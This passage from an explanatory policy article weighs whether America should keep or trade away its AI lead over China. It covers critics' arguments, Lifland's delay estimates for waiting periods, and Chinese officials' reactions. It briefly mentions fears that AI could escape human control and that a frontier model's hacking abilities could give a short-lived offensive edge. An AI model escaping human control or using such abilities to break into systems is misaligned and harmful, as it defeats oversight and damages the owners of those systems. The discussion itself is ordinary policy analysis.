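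Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead brings everything Amodei expects. A country with a better model still has to find the minerals and build the factories to make drones, then train the units that use them, and China is strong in manufacturing. He asks what the leading side could do to the other with its extra months, and whether the other could counter it. He also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes in discussing China that AI will obey whichever government owns it.

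Hacking is probably the best concrete example of a field where a short lead can matter. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built something like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first use of its hacking abilities. A few months would be enough to break into a lot of systems before their owners could fix them. But this doesn't show that a short lead would decide a war.

A very long lead may also be dangerous. In a March 2025 report that Bauschard cites, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, the 24-month lead in Anthropic's better scenario could be less stable than it looks. Bauschard's argument implies less harm from falling a few months behind and more danger in getting far ahead, and both are reasons to worry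 less about giving up some of the lead.

### Months of delay, or years and a treaty?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks that even the extra year or two Amodei wants would be far too little. The group thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). America's lead is much shorter than that, so the group thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

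Lifland also estimates the delay Amodei's proposals would produce. The figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland assumes that labs apply the waiting period to every improvement.

| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
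| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run has even less effect. The group estimates from its model that a six-week delay of this kind holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly low.

These delays are so short that the risk of China catching up is a weak objection to them. Even the longest is shorter than the average American lead of seven months, and Chinese labs would probably slow down a little too. But the delays are also much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, let alone the many years that Lifland wants. If America started with a seven-month lead, it could halt for five years without China drawing level only if it cut off everything it supplies to Chinese labs and those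 labs got only 12% of their progress from their own resources. There is no evidence that they depend on America that much.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants American labs to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is close to Amodei's plan. They disagree mainly about what to do first, since Amodei opposes a pause and wants to keep the export controls in place during any talks.

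Chinese officials have criticized his approach. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry also objected, according to *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

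Anthropic says talks are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead, because it then has more influence. Goldstein and Salib argued the reverse, that a close race gives both sides a reason to stop. China's reaction in September is some evidence that containment makes cooperation harder, but governments often reject in public what they later discuss in private. Singer thinks Beijing's position may well change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

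In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help either country respond to an accident, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone builds AI.
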